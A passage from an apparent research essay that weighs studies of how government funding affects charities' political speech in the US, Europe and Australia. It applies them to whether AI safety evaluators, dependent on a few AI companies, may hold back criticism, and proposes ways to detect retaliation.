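The sociologists used two sets of data. In the larger, leaders of 1,236 religious congregations across the United States answered questions in 1998 about eight kinds of political activity, such as organizing a march, lobbying officials or hosting a candidate. About 3% of congregations received government money for social services. Of these, 59% had done at least one of the eight things, compared with 41% of the congregations without government money. After the sociologists adjusted for size, theology, race, location and involvement in the community, the funded congregations were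 still at least as active in every category, and their odds of having organized a demonstration or march were more than three times those of the other congregations.

The other data came from 229 nonprofits in Minneapolis and St. Paul, which researchers first interviewed in 1980 and revisited until 1994, when 156 remained. With these repeated interviews, Chaves and colleagues could check whether an organization that received government money in one period lobbied less in the next. They found either more lobbying among the funded organizations or no difference.

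Government money can make charities less politically active, because they fear losing it and because their staff spend time on paperwork. But it also gives them something to lobby for. The funder often needs the charity too, because few other organizations can run the service. Chaves and colleagues cite a study of New York State in which public agencies and nonprofits reported almost the same degree of dependence on each other. An agency in that position would hurt itself by cancelling a contract to punish a critic.

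Chaves and colleagues measured political activity rather than criticism of the funder, so their result is less reassuring than it sounds. A charity that lobbies for a larger grant counts as active, and so does a church that registers voters for the mayor who funds it. Chaves and colleagues mention that some of Chicago's major African American churches were relatively passive during the civil rights movement because they relied on Mayor Richard Daley's patronage. A similar count of AI safety organizations' publications might show no chilling effect even if there were one. An organization funded by Anthropic's staff could publish often about the dangers of AI and lobby for laws that Anthropic supports without ever criticizing the company.

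Evidence from Europe also points the other way. *Does government funding depoliticize non-governmental organizations?* uses the European Union's Transparency Register, where organizations that try to influence EU policy declare their funding and lobbying spending. Groups that got a larger share of their budgets from governments spent substantially less on lobbying. The American researchers found much the same results as before when they also used budget share, so the choice of measure doesn't explain the disagreement. The kind of organization studied may explain it, because Chaves and colleagues left out groups whose main purpose is political, whereas every group in the register has some interest in lobbying. If so, the American result applies better to evaluators and the European one to campaigning groups. But lobbying budgets don't measure candour either, and groups that prefer running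 services to lobbying may attract more government money.

American charities hold back from legal lobbying because they misunderstand the rules. The law bars them from endorsing candidates but allows some lobbying. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Polarization's Chilling Effect on Advocacy* gives the example of a homeless shelter's director, who can lobby officials about a zoning change that would block the shelter's expansion. The political scientist Jeffrey Berry surveyed charity executives in 2000 and reported in *A Voice for Nonprofits* (2003), written with David Arons, that 68% wrongly believed their organizations couldn't lobby at all if they received any government money. In follow-up interviews, executives stated the mistaken rule with complete confidence.

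This is the clearest example of exaggerated fear in any of these fields, because anyone can check the executives' belief against the law. Powerful people can also encourage such mistakes. In 2003, while Congress was debating the future of Head Start, a federal programme for young children, an official wrote to warn the organizations that ran it that federal law restricted their political activities. The president of their national association replied that staff could say what they liked to Congress as long as they didn't spend federal money on it, and complained that the letter had discouraged them from speaking.

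A charity that misunderstands the law can ask a lawyer, and an evaluator can ask one about its contract. Some evaluators may find that they are freer to speak than they thought. But their main worry is whether an AI company will choose them to test its next model, and a lawyer can't tell them that.

*Silencing Dissent* (Maddison, Denniss and Hamilton, 2004) argues that the Australian federal government of John Howard, in power since 1996, discouraged charities from criticizing it. A survey was emailed to about 750 organizations that take part in public debate, and 290 responded. Of these, 90% believed that organizations that dissented risked losing their funding, and 74% believed that charities were under pressure to make their public statements agree with government policy. About 70% of the organizations that received government money reported that it restricted their ability to comment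 on policy. One respondent wrote, "We would be unwise to bite the hand that feeds us."

The fear had some basis. The government had stopped funding National Shelter, a housing group that earlier governments had supported for 23 years, and the group's chairman blamed the minister's dislike of criticism. About 30 women's organizations had received grants under one programme in 1995–96, and its replacement at first funded only three. Their contracts required them to get written approval before publishing work produced under the grant. The head of the government's women's office said too many groups had received money before. Both explanations could be true, since a government that wants to fund fewer groups still has to choose which ones to drop.

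Even so, 58% of the respondents said their organizations often criticized the federal government. If both percentages refer to all the respondents, at least 48% both believed that dissent put funding at risk and reported frequent criticism. So even widespread fear of a penalty doesn't reliably produce silence. The survey can't show how much more these organizations would have said if they had felt safe. Only organizations that took part in public debate were invited, so the survey would have missed any that had already withdrawn from it. People who felt aggrieved also had more reason to reply.

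Clive Hamilton and Sarah Maddison later edited a book with the same title. In *Is dissent being silenced in Australia?*, Norton (2007) asked how silenced dissenters could be if a leading publisher had released their book and two major newspapers had printed long extracts. This is a fair question about the book's broader claims, but people who write books about silencing are a poor sample of those who might be silent. A housing charity with one government funder has more to lose from speaking out than a professor does.

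Maddison and colleagues repeated the survey on a larger scale in 2017, when 1,462 people from nonprofits responded. Maddison said in the Human Rights Law Centre's *Australian Charities Forced on ‘Insidious’ Path of Silence* (2017) that the period of open government hostility had passed, but charities had learned from it and were silencing themselves. Pursuit, the University of Melbourne's magazine, reports that many were cautious about dissent because they feared losing government funding. If Maddison is right, fear can persist after the hostility that caused it ends. The survey alone can't establish this, because charities in 2017 still depended on public money and may have had new reasons to be careful.

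### How well the comparisons fit AI safety

Some of these findings support realistic fear, some exaggerated fear, and one suggests no chilling effect at all.

| Finding | What it suggests | Main difference from AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| Managers favour analysts who rate their companies highly | Realistic fear of a small, hidden penalty | Analysts have clients who reward bluntness |
| Chinese authorities refuse some scholars archives and visas | Realistic fear, though perhaps too much of it | A government can also detain people |
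| 68% of US charity executives misunderstood the law on lobbying | Exaggerated fear | Charities can look up the law, but companies' reactions are unwritten |
| US congregations and charities with government money are no less politically active | No chilling effect on activity | Much of the activity doesn't criticize the funder |
| European groups with more government money lobby less | A possible chilling effect | The measure is spending, not criticism |
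| Australian charities expected penalties and often criticized anyway | Partly realistic fear that did not silence most of them | Charities speak for members who expect them to complain |

AI safety organizations have very few companies to depend on. An analyst who follows fifteen companies and angers one of them can still do most of the job. An evaluator that loses one of its three partners loses a third of its access, or more if that company has the most advanced models. Having so few partners raises L in the inequality V > p × L, so a smaller risk is enough to keep the evaluator quiet. Several China scholars advised students to design projects that didn't depend on a single archive, or on China at all. Evaluators can partly follow that advice by testing models that anyone can download, as METR has done, but those models tend to be months behind the leading companies' best.

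The field also has few funders, which makes it more like the Australian charities than the American congregations. A congregation that loses a government grant can live on its members' donations. Many safety organizations have no such income, and several of their likely donors made their money at the same company. But unlike a government, those donors don't have a single policy, so a critic could lose one without losing the rest.

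None of these studies measures the effect of close friendships with the people one criticizes. The closest comparison is with China, where the authorities pass warnings to scholars through their colleagues, which works because the scholars care what happens to those colleagues. In AI safety, similar pressure can arise without anyone arranging it. A reviewer may know that a harsh report will embarrass a friend who built the system, and may soften it for that reason alone, without considering access or money. If friendship matters as much as some people in the field suspect, safety organizations face more pressure than the evidence from other fields suggests.

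Mutual dependence should protect an evaluator that finds flaws in an AI company's methods much better than one that concludes the company should stop. The findings of Chaves and colleagues seem encouraging because AI companies need evaluators, but they need something different from what governments need from charities. A charity that runs a shelter provides the same beds whatever its director says about housing policy, so the government can tolerate the criticism and still get what it paid for. An AI company wants a credible judgment of its models, so it benefits from some criticism, but a verdict that a model is too dangerous to release would hurt the company far more than the report's credibility would help it.

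An American charity for children with intellectual disabilities received more than $4 million from its state and wanted to campaign against the state's spending cuts. It split into two organizations, one that kept the state contracts and one that campaigned. A safety organization could separate its testing from its advocacy in the same way. This would protect the testers only if the AI company believed the two groups were independent, which is unlikely if they share donors, directors and an office.

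Evaluators could also use Chen and Matsumoto's method to find out whether companies punish them. Each evaluator could record how many days a company takes to answer a question, how many of the evaluator's requests it grants and how early it provides each model. A neutral party could then compare how the company treated the evaluator in the months before and after each critical report, and how it treated evaluators that published nothing critical in that period. Data from a handful of evaluators couldn't reveal a difference as small as five percentage points. But if a company that usually answered within three days took three weeks after every critical report, a few cases would be enough to show the change.
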